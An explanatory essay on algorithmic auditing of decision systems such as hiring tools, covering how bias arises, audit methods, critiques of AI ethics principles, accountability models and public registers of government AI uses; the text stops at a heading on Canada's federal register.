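# Algorithmic auditing as enforcement of AI ethics principles, and transparency as public accountability for bias

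## Decision systems, systematic bias and the audit

Algorithmic auditing means examining software that helps to make decisions about people, and the organisations behind it, against a stated standard. Employers use such software to choose whom to interview, and banks use it to choose who gets a loan. Many organisations that build or use it have published AI ethics principles, which usually promise fairness and transparency. Advocates of auditing argue that these principles have little force until somebody tests the software against them, and that an organisation is not really transparent about bias unless it has to answer for that bias in public. Critics reply that a weak audit can give a bad system a good reputation.

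A *decision system* is software that makes, scores or recommends decisions about people, together with the staff and rules around it. Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that screens applicants for warehouse jobs. The software company is the *vendor*, and the chain, which uses the tool on real people, is the *deployer*. The tool compares each applicant's form and CV with the records of the chain's current employees and returns a score from 0 to 100. The chain's recruiters open only the applications that score 70 or more. The vendor wrote the software, but the chain chose the cut-off and told its recruiters what to do with the scores, so the decision system includes the work of both companies.

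*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from random people in its own database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5, which meant "do not recommend", and employers typically rejected them without a further look.

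### How bias enters

*Systematic bias* is a repeated disadvantage for a group across many decisions. It differs from a single error, such as software misreading one CV. The law is mostly concerned with *protected groups*, which discrimination law defines by characteristics such as sex or race.

The most familiar source of bias is the data. If the supermarket chain has mostly hired men for its warehouses, its staff records mostly describe men, and details more common on men's CVs will tend to raise the score. Removing the question about sex doesn't fix this, because other details carry some of the same information. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined a recommender at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which lists 100 candidates for each vacancy. Jobindex had removed names and photos from its recruiters' search results in 2021, but the lists still included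 women at only 0.64 times the rate of men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned recruiters' habits from the years when they still saw names and faces, though they did not test that explanation.

Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict. No staff record has a column for "good employee", so the vendor has to pick a measurable substitute. A tool that predicts resemblance to current staff will favour the kind of person the chain already hires. One that predicts how long people stay will mark down applicants who resemble those who left, even if those people left because a manager treated them badly. A tool can predict its target accurately and still be biased. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximises a lender's overall profit but turns down creditworthy minority applicants,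 because the training data reflects the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

Decision tools sometimes reward a trait that nobody intended them to reward. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports experiments in which large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, assessed CVs. The models favoured CVs they had written. In simulated hiring rounds, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own CVs. Whether this harms a protected group depends on which applicants use which chatbot, and a vendor is unlikely to know that.

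The gap between groups' pass rates also depends on the cut-off. Suppose that the hiring tool's scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 60 for men, an average of 57.5 for women and a standard deviation of 10 for both. With a cut-off of 50, about 84% of men and 77% of women pass, so women pass at roughly nine-tenths of the men's rate. With a cut-off of 70, the figures are 16% and 11%, so women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate, even though the scores and the software are the same. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found a similar effect when a language model rated job candidates. White applicants passed more often than others when the pass mark was 4, but the racial groups passed at nearly equal rates when it was 3.

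Vendor and deployer may not even agree on the cut-off. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) recount a dispute over Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots in a trial by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored the 99% confidence threshold the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used the product's default setting of 80%.

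Finally, staff can add bias to a score or remove some of it. At Jobindex, recruiters removed some. If the portal had contacted the candidates at the top of each list, it would have reached women at 0.70 times the rate of men. Recruiters who ignored the list and searched for themselves contacted women at 0.81 times the men's rate, and those who looked at the list before searching contacted them at 0.85 times the men's rate. Both figures are well above 0.70, but the difference between them is hard to interpret because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for.

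Human judgement can also be biased, so it is not a general remedy. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 fictitious applications with randomly assigned names and qualifications to US employers in 2016 and 2017. For management jobs, where recruiters have to guess at interpersonal and analytical skill from a CV, employers called back Black men 5.1 percentage points less often than White men. For office and administrative support jobs, the gap was 1.7 points. These jobs differ in other ways too, so the comparison shows where the gap is larger but does not fully explain why. If the supermarket chain uses the tool to screen out some applicants and then leaves its recruiters to judge "fit", the recruiters could still introduce bias even if the tool's scores had none.

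### Why a single decision cannot show it

A woman applies to the chain, scores 64 and hears nothing back. She can't tell from her score whether she lost points because of her sex or because she has never worked in a warehouse.

The best-known hiring experiment shows how little one outcome reveals about bias. In the early 2000s the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 US job advertisements with invented CVs of matching quality, some under names common among White Americans and some under names common among Black Americans. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) reports that 9.65% of the applications with White-sounding names received a call, compared with 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. White-sounding names therefore received about 50% more callbacks, as *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) says. Black-sounding names received a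 third fewer, though some accounts wrongly say half as many. Despite this large difference, more than nine in ten applications from either group received no call, so no single applicant could have told from the lack of a call that anything was wrong.

Even a thousand applications may be too few to measure discrimination by a single employer precisely. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) used an experiment that sent up to 1,000 applications to each of 108 large US firms. Across the whole experiment, applicants with distinctively Black names received 7% fewer contacts. The estimates for individual firms were so noisy that they sorted 97 of the firms into four broad grades instead of ranking them from first to last.

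Small numbers can also suggest bias where there may be none. Under a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, US regulators treat a group's *selection rate* (the share of its members who receive the favourable decision) as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply to one of the chain's warehouses, and 8 of the men and 6 of the women pass. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the rule. If one more woman had passed, it would have been 87.5%. The federal guidelines, as reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), let regulators look at a longer period, or at the same procedure's results elsewhere, when the numbers are "too small to be reliable".

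But pooling decisions that don't belong together can hide bias. Across all the applications that pymetrics screened, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well within the rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Similarly, they note, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could look balanced in total. Bias is therefore a property of whichever set of decisions someone chooses to examine.

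### Audits, tests, impact assessments and certificates

Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an "audit", whether it measures discrimination, checks accuracy or tries to work out how the software functions. In a narrower and more useful sense, an *audit* is an examination of a system or an organisation against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported finding. A *test* is a single measurement of how a system behaves. Sending the hiring tool 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's first name and comparing the scores is a test. It becomes part of an audit when an auditor has said beforehand what difference would count as a failure, has looked at how the chain's recruiters use the scores, and reports a conclusion to someone.

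*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed experts and reviewed 435 auditing tools, divided an audit into seven stages. The auditor works out which system might be doing harm, chooses the norms to apply, gathers information, analyses performance, communicates the results and presses for change. Gathering information counts as two stages, one for systems that give auditors a means of access and one for systems that don't. Most of what people picture as a "bias audit" belongs to a single stage, the analysis of performance.

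An *impact assessment* is a forecast of whom the tool might harm and how, usually written by the vendor or the chain before the tool goes into use. An audit can look at what the tool has done. A *certificate* is a statement that a system or organisation met some standard on some date. It may rest on a thorough audit or a thin one, and an applicant learns little from it unless the standard and the evidence are public too.

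All of these can contribute to *accountability*, a relation in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a *forum* that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum can be a regulator, a court or the public.

### From matched testers to algorithm audits

The algorithm audit comes more from civil rights work than from accounting. According to Vecchione and colleagues, American civic groups and researchers surveyed discrimination in their own towns in the 1940s and 1950s. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so these groups had to persuade people with evidence. Sometimes they later met with the people they had studied to discuss the results.

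In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which pairs of testers, alike in every relevant way except race, asked about the same home. The results influenced federal policy, and audit studies became a tool for enforcing civil rights law. Researchers also applied the method to hiring, and gradually replaced live testers with invented letters and CVs, partly because no two people are exactly alike and partly because testers who expect discrimination may behave in ways that provoke it. Both versions deceive people and waste their time. But courts have accepted classic audit studies as legal, according to Urman et al. (2024), and there is often no other way to document the discrimination.

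Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, carried the idea over to online platforms. Their opening case is older than the web. American Airlines owned SABRE, the computer system through which travel agents booked flights on many airlines, and its staff had noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen. The company arranged the display to favour its own flights, and its president told Congress that this was the reason for having built the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, whose behaviour depends on personal data as much as on code, and they proposed five kinds of audit:

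- In a *code audit*, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it.
- In a *noninvasive user audit*, they ask ordinary users what the platform showed them, or collect those users' records with their consent.
- In a *scraping audit*, they send the platform repeated queries and record the answers.
- In a *sock puppet audit*, they write programs that pose as users, and vary one trait at a time.
- In a *crowdsourced audit*, they recruit real people to do what the sock puppets would do.

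They thought the crowdsourced version was the most promising, largely because a US computer crime law seemed to forbid using a program to pose as a user, but not paying people to do what the program would have done.

The move online changed the purpose of the method. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one company. Sandvig and colleagues expected such companies to resist. They also pointed out that financial auditors compare a firm's books with an agreed standard, and that no such standard yet existed for algorithms.

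### The wave of ethics principles

In the years that followed, organisations instead produced many statements of principle. A survey that closed in April 2019 found 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84, followed by justice and fairness in 68.

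The issuers also agreed less than these counts suggest. Some took transparency to mean publishing source code, and others took it to mean explaining in plain words what data a system used. Later counts covered more documents, with much the same result. The Council of Europe (2020) reviewed 116 and found that they tended to agree on generic principles but "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice". *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200.

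None of the 84 documents was binding law, and 24 of them addressed only the issuer's own staff, members or similar organisations. Proposals to achieve transparency through audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. The vendor of the hiring tool could have signed up to nearly any of these texts, declared its product fair and carried on selling it without anyone checking the claim.

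## Why transparency has to include answering for bias

Such claims need auditing because a principle affects what an organisation does only if somebody can tell when the organisation has broken it. Detecting systematic bias requires comparing many decisions, and usually only the organisation and its suppliers hold the records. Finding a disparity changes little unless someone can make the organisation explain it and impose a penalty if the explanation is poor. So an organisation that publishes information but answers to nobody has not given people the protection from bias they expect from transparency.

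The conclusion depends partly on how "transparency" is defined. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports little consensus on what algorithmic transparency means. Someone who uses "transparency" only for publishing information could accept the whole argument and call the result accountability. The choice of word matters less than whether an organisation can take credit for answering for its decisions when it has only published some data.

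### The case against principles

The bluntest attack on published principles comes from Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. Munn calls them meaningless, isolated and toothless.

On this account, the principles are meaningless because a company can read almost anything into them. Under the Montreal principles, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Information technology helps people communicate and trade, but it also adds to carbon emissions, which harm other creatures, and the principle gives no way to weigh one against the other. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI in the name of sustainability. The hiring tool's vendor could define "fair" as "the same software scores everybody", and its product would comply without any changes.

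AI ethics principles are isolated because they are introduced into companies and university courses that mostly ignore ethics. Munn cites a study of 12 Australian university curricula, which taught professional conduct but not the effects of technology on society. In another survey, of more than 200 women with long careers in Silicon Valley, 60% reported unwanted sexual advances. This evidence is only loosely connected to biased software, since unrepresentative staff records or a badly chosen cut-off can produce bias in a company where everybody means well.

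The charge that AI ethics principles are toothless is the most important one for auditing. In 2019 Google announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review whether its projects broke its AI principles, but the council would have had no power to stop a project. Munn also argues that principles help companies put off legislation, because a company that appears to regulate itself can carry on in the meantime without fear of lawsuits or fines.

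Munn supports these charges with studies of software developers. McNamara and colleagues told some students and professional developers to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference between them and a control group. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies that were developing AI. All of them said ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. In a later study of start-ups, Vakkuri and colleagues reported "complete ignorance of ethical consideration".

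Five companies are too few to describe an industry. The experiment is better evidence because it had a control group, but it tested only what happens when developers hear about a code, which is roughly all that happens with most published principles. It didn't test what developers would do if they expected an auditor to check their work against the code six months later.

Munn suggests thinking both more broadly, about injustice and the power of technology companies, and more narrowly, about things that people can measure and correct. For example, if a face analysis program makes more mistakes on darker skin because its training images mostly show light-skinned people, researchers can assemble a more balanced set. In the narrower approach, auditing and documentation let people see how a system behaves. Somebody then has to be able to act on what they see, by having the product redesigned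 or the service stopped. Munn adds that this has to be backed by enforcement, such as lawsuits, fines or a ban from a jurisdiction. Regulators need evidence to justify a fine, and if a company doesn't face the prospect of one, it can decide for itself whether to act on the evidence.

### What defenders of guidelines get right

Defenders of guidelines reply that this criticism targets the weakest examples. A guideline can leave the definition of fairness open and still require the vendor to choose a measure, justify the choice, test the tool against it and publish the result. Someone with no training in ethics can then check whether the vendor has done so. One existing set of guidelines breaks seven broad principles into more than 70 requirements, some tied to particular phases of a project. Broad wording in the principles can even be useful, because some measures of fairness conflict and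 the best choice depends on the use.

Defenders of the guidelines see enforcement as a separate task, so they don't fault a guideline for lacking it. They point to the CE mark on products sold in the European Union, which manufacturers often award themselves by declaring that a product meets the required standards. A company could also make a legally binding promise to follow a guideline, and would then be liable for breaking it. Defenders also say that Munn's alternative is not new, since most guidelines already call for transparency, and several call for audits and for consultation with the people affected.

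This reply largely answers the charge that principles are meaningless. The vendor's vague promise of fairness can become a specific promise that women will pass at no less than 90% of the men's rate in every job each year, which an auditor can test. Principles can therefore supply the standard for an audit, so calling them useless goes too far.

The reply is weaker on enforcement. A manufacturer may sign its own CE declaration, but the law sets the requirements, and public authorities can take a product off the market if the declaration is false. The example therefore supports Munn. Some voluntary guidelines already call for audits, but this doesn't help much, since a vendor can ignore that part along with the rest. Guidelines that tell companies to develop an ethical culture have the same weakness, because the companies that most need one are the least likely to comply.

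### Auditing a company against its own principles

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) take a position between these two in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*. They would keep the principles but have an auditor check an organisation's present or past behaviour against them. They intend this *ethics-based auditing* to cover legal conduct that may still be wrong.

At the supermarket chain, such an audit would have three parts. The auditor would examine why the chain uses the tool and the reasoning behind its decisions (a functionality audit), read the software (a code audit) and measure how its scores affect applicants (an impact audit). The auditor would repeat all three as the software changed. The auditor could be a government body, a contractor or a unit of the chain itself, as long as it was outside the normal chain of command.

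The organisation can choose which principles to follow. If two definitions of fairness conflict, Mökander and colleagues care less about which one it picks than about whether it states and defends the choice openly. This lets people examine a hiring tool without first settling long-running disputes in moral philosophy, but it also lets a vendor pick an easy standard, pass the audit and advertise the result. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not tell managers how to act on its findings, and that it leads to good outcomes only when combined with justifiable values and "sincere intentions".

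To stop auditors from going easy on their clients, they suggest that both auditor and system owner should lose their licences when a system fails. Someone must issue those licences, so the proposal already assumes a public authority. Mökander and Floridi (2021) make this point more explicitly in a shorter commentary, *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*. They list 16 constraints on the method, including a lack of clarity about who audits whom, and warn that power differences may prevent anyone from correcting the flaws an audit reveals. They conclude that governments should keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions and should authorise independent agencies to carry out the audits. This is close to Munn's narrow alternative. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much good a voluntary audit can do before such agencies exist.

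### The parts of accountability

The most widely used model of accountability in this field comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) explains that Bovens distinguished accountability as a virtue, like honesty, from accountability as a mechanism through which other people can hold someone to account. A vendor that describes its software as "accountable" is treating accountability as a quality of the product, whereas the mechanism needs at least two parties.

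Bovens's version of this mechanism is the relation between actor and forum described earlier. The actor gives an explanation (the *account*), the forum questions the actor and passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun finds all these parts in the Magna Carta of 1215. The barons were to elect 25 from among themselves as a forum. If the king or his officials broke the charter, any four of the 25 could bring the complaint to him and demand immediate redress. If he refused, the barons could use force.

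Kun describes accountability for AI as a similar sequence. The forum requests an explanation, the actor responds, and the two discuss the response. The forum then passes judgement and imposes a sanction, and the actor changes the system. If the discussion leaves something unclear, the forum can ask for more information. Kun observes that work on AI usually concentrates on the request and the response and often leaves out the discussion. Kun also holds that there is no accountability without a sanction.

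Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that applying the model requires deciding who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. With software, even deciding who is accountable is difficult. The paper returns to a list of obstacles that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, drew up in 1996, including that many people contribute to the same outcome and that people blame the computer. A recruiter at the supermarket chain can tell an applicant that the system rejected her, the chain can say that it bought the system in good faith, and the vendor can say that the chain chose the cut-off.

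Suppose the chain publishes a file showing the sex, score and result of every applicant in the past year, with the names removed. This would be a generous release, since a description of the tool alone would leave out even the pass rates, but it would still supply only some of the parts.

| Part of accountability | What the data release supplies |
|---|---|
| Actor | The name of the chain, but not who there or at the vendor is responsible for each choice |
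| Forum | Nobody in particular, although anyone can download the file |
| Account | The pass rates of men and women, but no reasons for the criteria or the cut-off |
| Questioning | Nothing, because the chain has no duty to reply |
| Judgement | Readers' opinions, which do not bind the chain |
| Consequences | Bad publicity, if a journalist notices |

Metcalf and colleagues say that companies have acted after audits that made headlines, but did so voluntarily, out of goodwill or to keep the public's trust. Bad publicity could lose a supermarket customers, but the vendor of its hiring tool has much less to fear because most applicants have never heard of it.

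### True explanations and a hidden disparity

A data release can show a disparity without giving reasons for it. Explanations to individuals can do the reverse, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the chain and need 70 points to pass. The tool awards up to 80 points for experience, licences and availability for shifts. It adds 20 points for anyone without an employment gap longer than six months in the past five years. On the first part, men's and women's scores have the same distribution. In each group, 200 score at least 70, 400 score from 50 to 69, and 400 score below 50.

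The extra points decide the result only for the people who scored from 50 to 69. Among them, 80% of the men but 40% of the women have no long gap, because more of the women have taken time off to look after children. So 320 of these men and 160 of these women pass. Another 200 men and 200 women pass without needing the extra points, which brings the totals to 520 men and 360 women. The women's selection rate is 36% and the men's is 52%, so the impact ratio is 0.69, well below the four-fifths threshold.

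The chain then sends every rejected applicant an accurate letter. One woman learns that she scored 61, and that she would have scored 81 if she had not been out of work for most of one year. A man with the same record gets the same letter. The tool doesn't use sex as an input, so even a full list of inputs would show that her sex did not directly lower her score.

Software that generates explanations can have the same limitation. Mökander and colleagues discuss SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. They warn that such tools may not show whether a protected characteristic has unjustifiably influenced the prediction through a *proxy*, another input that carries some of the same information. In this example, the employment gap is the proxy.

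The rejected applicants could not calculate the disparity even if they all met and compared their letters. They would count 640 women and 480 men, but they would count the same numbers if 1,280 women and 960 men had applied and half of each group had passed. They might notice that the employment gap decided the outcome for 240 of the women and only 80 of the men, which would be a good reason for suspicion. To calculate the selection rates, though, they would also need to know how many women and men passed, and the chain and its vendor hold those records.

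Even the selection rates would not show whether the chain had done anything wrong. People with recent gaps in employment may perform worse in its warehouses, or the tool may reward unbroken employment only because most current staff have it. Somebody has to ask the chain which explanation is right and check its answer. If the answer is poor, somebody has to be able to make the chain drop the 20 points. In this example, any cut-off would then pass men and women at the same rate.

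Individual explanations are still worth having. An applicant whose letter mentions a gap that never happened can ask the chain to correct it. Metcalf and colleagues describe how drivers used European data protection law to take the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to court over data on their earnings, work assignments and suspensions. The drivers won because they had a forum that could force the companies to answer, and the companies had to disclose the data and the logic behind its use.

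### Seeing, understanding and controlling

People can see a system without understanding how it works, or understand it without being able to control it. *Seeing without knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, questions the assumption that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it, and sets out ten limits of transparency.

Reading a model's code is often a poor way to find bias, because discrimination usually comes from the training process rather than a line that a programmer wrote. Even the people who maintain a model may not understand all of it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, quote a developer of Pensim2, a British model for pensions policy, who could follow the calculations in its spreadsheets but had "no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place". An outsider has less time and usually less expertise, and the organisation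 may be using a different version by the time they finish.

Kemper and Kolkman conclude that transparency has value only if it finds a *critical audience*, meaning people who are able and willing to examine what an organisation discloses. They give the example of the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open source so that anybody could inspect it, but very few people looked at the documentation. The developers also felt that openness made people less inclined to dispute the results. People seem to have trusted the model because somebody could have checked it, even though hardly anybody did. This is the developers' impression, and job applicants might take more interest in a system that rejected them than people took in a model of national energy use. But the example shows that an organisation can gain credibility from openness without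 facing more scrutiny.

Expert reviewers can also share the assumptions of the people they review. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed Pensim2, was well qualified because it used the same type of model. For the same reason, Kemper and Kolkman think, it was unlikely to question whether that type of model was suitable. A reviewer who builds hiring tools that learn from current employees may check the arithmetic but never ask whether those employees are the right standard for choosing new ones.

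Better communication can solve part of this problem. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* takes up Ananny and Crawford's suggestion that the limits of transparency are "openings", and proposes explaining public-sector systems in ways that are relevant and useful to different audiences. A plain explanation of the hiring tool might well help an applicant understand it, but she would still have no way to change it.

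In a German investigation, journalists tested software that scored job candidates' personalities from video interviews, and found that adding a bookcase to the background changed the scores considerably. The flaw is obvious even to a non-expert, but the journalists could only publish their finding and had no power to make anyone act on it. Rejected candidates would also struggle to challenge the software. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a candidate would not necessarily know that software had made the decision. To win in court, the candidate would also have to show that the product was flawed and had cost them an opportunity.

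### The public as a third party

Metcalf and colleagues argue that a regulator with power over the vendor needs oversight too. The regulator depends on the companies it regulates for information and often for the methods of measurement, and over time it tends to adopt their idea of what counts as compliance. Metcalf and colleagues therefore add the public as a third party to Bovens's actor and forum. The public must be able to challenge the regulator, mainly through the courts.

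American law currently makes this difficult, they say, because bias affects groups while courts mostly deal with injuries to individuals. To sue in a US federal court, people generally have to show that they have suffered a concrete injury or are about to, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. Robert Williams was able to sue the Detroit police in 2021 because face recognition software had led them to arrest him wrongfully. Other Black residents of Detroit, who ran a higher risk of the same mistake, had no similar claim while they were only at risk.

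Lack of access to evidence is another obstacle. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video creators claimed that YouTube's filters discriminated against them by restricting their videos. They cited Timnit Gebru, who had helped to lead Google's ethical AI team and had complained about biased filtering tools. The court said it had no way of knowing whether YouTube, which Google's parent company owns, used those tools, and it dismissed the discrimination claim for lack of evidence of intentional discrimination. The company held the documents that might have shown what the filters did, and it had no duty to publish them. Metcalf and colleagues add that companies have a reason not to investigate such matters even in private, since they may be liable if they know about a danger and fail to act.

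They look to environmental law for a solution. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, many large projects need an environmental assessment before they can go ahead. Opponents who think the assessment is inadequate can sue the government agency that accepted it, which is easier than proving that the developer has injured them. Communities used such lawsuits to argue that agencies had ignored the concentration of pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods, and the federal government later required agencies to consider it. In the same way, if a regulator accepted a report on the hiring tool that never compared men's and women's pass rates, a women's organisation could ask a court to send it back.

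The approach depends on a law that requires assessments and on groups that can pay for lawyers and expert witnesses. Metcalf and colleagues also acknowledge that environmental cases often depend on whether the agency followed the proper procedure, and a court may never decide who is right about the harm. So a biased hiring tool could survive such a challenge if its paperwork was thorough.

### Accountability without disclosure

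Some computer scientists question whether accountability needs disclosure. "Accountable Algorithms", a law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, makes the best-known version of this argument. It proposes using cryptography to show that an organisation followed its own rules without revealing them.

The hiring tool's vendor could do this in two steps. Before the hiring round, it would publish a *commitment*, a string of characters calculated from the scoring rule. The string reveals nothing useful about the rule, but the vendor can't switch to a different rule later without being caught. After each decision, the vendor would supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that lets a checker verify, without seeing the rule, that the committed rule produced this score from this application. Applicants would know that the vendor had not made an exception against them. The vendor would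 keep its trade secrets, and applicants could not study the rule to cheat it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks accountability requires companies to publish their code. But the tool in the earlier example would pass the test, because it applies the same rule to everybody and the rule doesn't mention sex. The vendor could also use cryptography to prove further facts about the rule, such as the selection rates it produces for men and women, but somebody would first have to decide that those facts mattered and demand the proof. Somebody would also have to decide what should happen if the results were bad.

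Mökander and colleagues reach a similar compromise without the cryptography. They think full publication of an audit may be undesirable because it can expose personal data and trade secrets. Authorised auditors could see the sensitive parts, while the organisation is open about the procedure. That seems right for the code and the applicants' records. But if the group results also stayed secret, nobody outside could tell whether the regulator had been too lenient, a danger that worries Metcalf and colleagues. The public needs to know at least what standard the auditor used, what the audit found and what the organisation did about it.

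### How record-keeping changes the record

Auditors usually rely on records kept by the organisation's own staff, and a duty to keep those records can change how they work. Philip Agre observed in the 1990s that before a computer can track an activity, people have to break it down into units the computer can record, and that they then start to organise their work around those units. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) build on this idea, arguing that the same happens when organisations keep records in order to be accountable.

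They illustrate this with office attendance. When employers began counting how often staff scanned their badges, some employees came in, scanned their badges and left. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. Each new rule like this requires more monitoring and gives the people under it another reason to look for a way around it.

Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them said the changes were positive. Some respondents said staff had become more careful. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

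The survey recruited its respondents through an online panel and asked them to describe their own workplaces, so it can't show how common falsified records are. Most of the record-keeping also had little to do with bias. The most common reason for it, which 74% gave, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. But one credible account of staff who rewrote records for an audit is enough to show that an auditor shouldn't rely on records alone. If the supermarket chain's recruiters know that an auditor will read their reasons for rejecting people, they may learn to write better reasons and go on rejecting the same people. Selection rates are harder to misrepresent, at least if the auditor can check them against the applications.

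Record-keeping also creates risks for applicants. The chain has to record applicants' gender to compare men's and women's pass rates, and someone could later use that information for another purpose. Only 18% of the survey's respondents said data reuse was a concern for their organisation. The risk of reuse is a reason to limit who can see the records and how long the chain keeps them. An organisation that kept no such records would protect its applicants' privacy, but nobody, including the organisation itself, could tell whether it was discriminating.

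### Bias and power

A more radical objection is that the whole discussion is too narrow. Munn quotes Monika Zalnieriute, who says that focusing on procedural matters such as transparency diverts attention from the power of technology companies, and cites Julia Powles, who makes a similar complaint about focusing on bias. If critics spend their time on whether a hiring tool treats men and women equally, they may never ask why a few vendors should decide who gets an interview, or whether anyone should use such tools.

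Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives a good example of what a bias audit can miss. Some retailers use software to schedule shifts as efficiently as possible. This can leave workers with unpredictable hours and double shifts without sleep, which also harms their children. Data & Society blames the goals that the retailer sets, how it uses the software and who has the power to adjust it. An auditor who compared men's and women's shifts might find no difference, because the software treated both equally badly. The retailer could then advertise that the audit had found no bias. Mökander and Floridi include this kind of risk in their 16 constraints, saying that audits may reflect and reinforce existing power structures.

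The objection is correct about what a bias audit measures, but less convincing as a reason not to hold one. A woman who has lost a job because of a badly chosen criterion has a real complaint, whatever the size of the company that wrote the software. The bodies that can deal with her complaint also limit that company's power, if they can demand records and stop it from using a tool. Once such a body exists, lawmakers can give it a wider standard, such as one covering how much notice workers get of their shifts.

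How much an audit distracts from larger questions therefore depends a good deal on who sets its terms. If the vendor chooses the standard, it will probably choose one that doesn't threaten its business. Warehouse workers and rejected applicants might start by asking whether the chain needs the tool. Bovens's model allows that question because it doesn't limit what a forum may ask an actor to justify.

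## What public registers of algorithms show and leave out

Governments have tried disclosure on a large scale by publishing *registers*, public lists of the decision systems an authority uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so. A register might include a border agency's face recognition software, but would not normally include a private company's hiring tool. Registers are a good test of whether publication alone makes an authority answer for bias, because they require little else. If publication were enough, there should be some sign of it by now.

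### How a register works

In the United States, a 2020 executive order, which Congress later backed with a statute, requires federal agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI. According to the Department of Homeland Security's archived page *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), the requirement covers only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses, and only "to the extent practicable". The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the detailed rules.

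Staff at each agency fill in a form for every use of AI. One entry describes Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. DHS AI Explorer's *Mobile Fortify*, a page on an unofficial site that displays Department of Homeland Security data, shows fields for the app's status, the type of technology, the problem it should solve and its expected benefits, which include faster identification. The agency that uses the tool fills in all the fields, including those on safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

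The agency that writes a register's entries usually checks them too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO examined the only two cybersecurity tools in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, and officials said that one of them wasn't AI. The department admitted that it did not confirm whether listed tools were AI. Since October 2024 it has made a manager in each of its agencies responsible for accuracy, and a central official reviews the entries, but these managers and the official all work for the department.

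Agencies face few consequences for failing to disclose their AI uses. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order. Its officials told GAO (2026) that they could not determine why the agency had not published one earlier, because documents were missing and the responsible staff had changed. GAO can criticise an agency but can't fine it. The DHS inspector general found 66 uses on an internal list that officials had left off the public one without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

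### Canada's federal register

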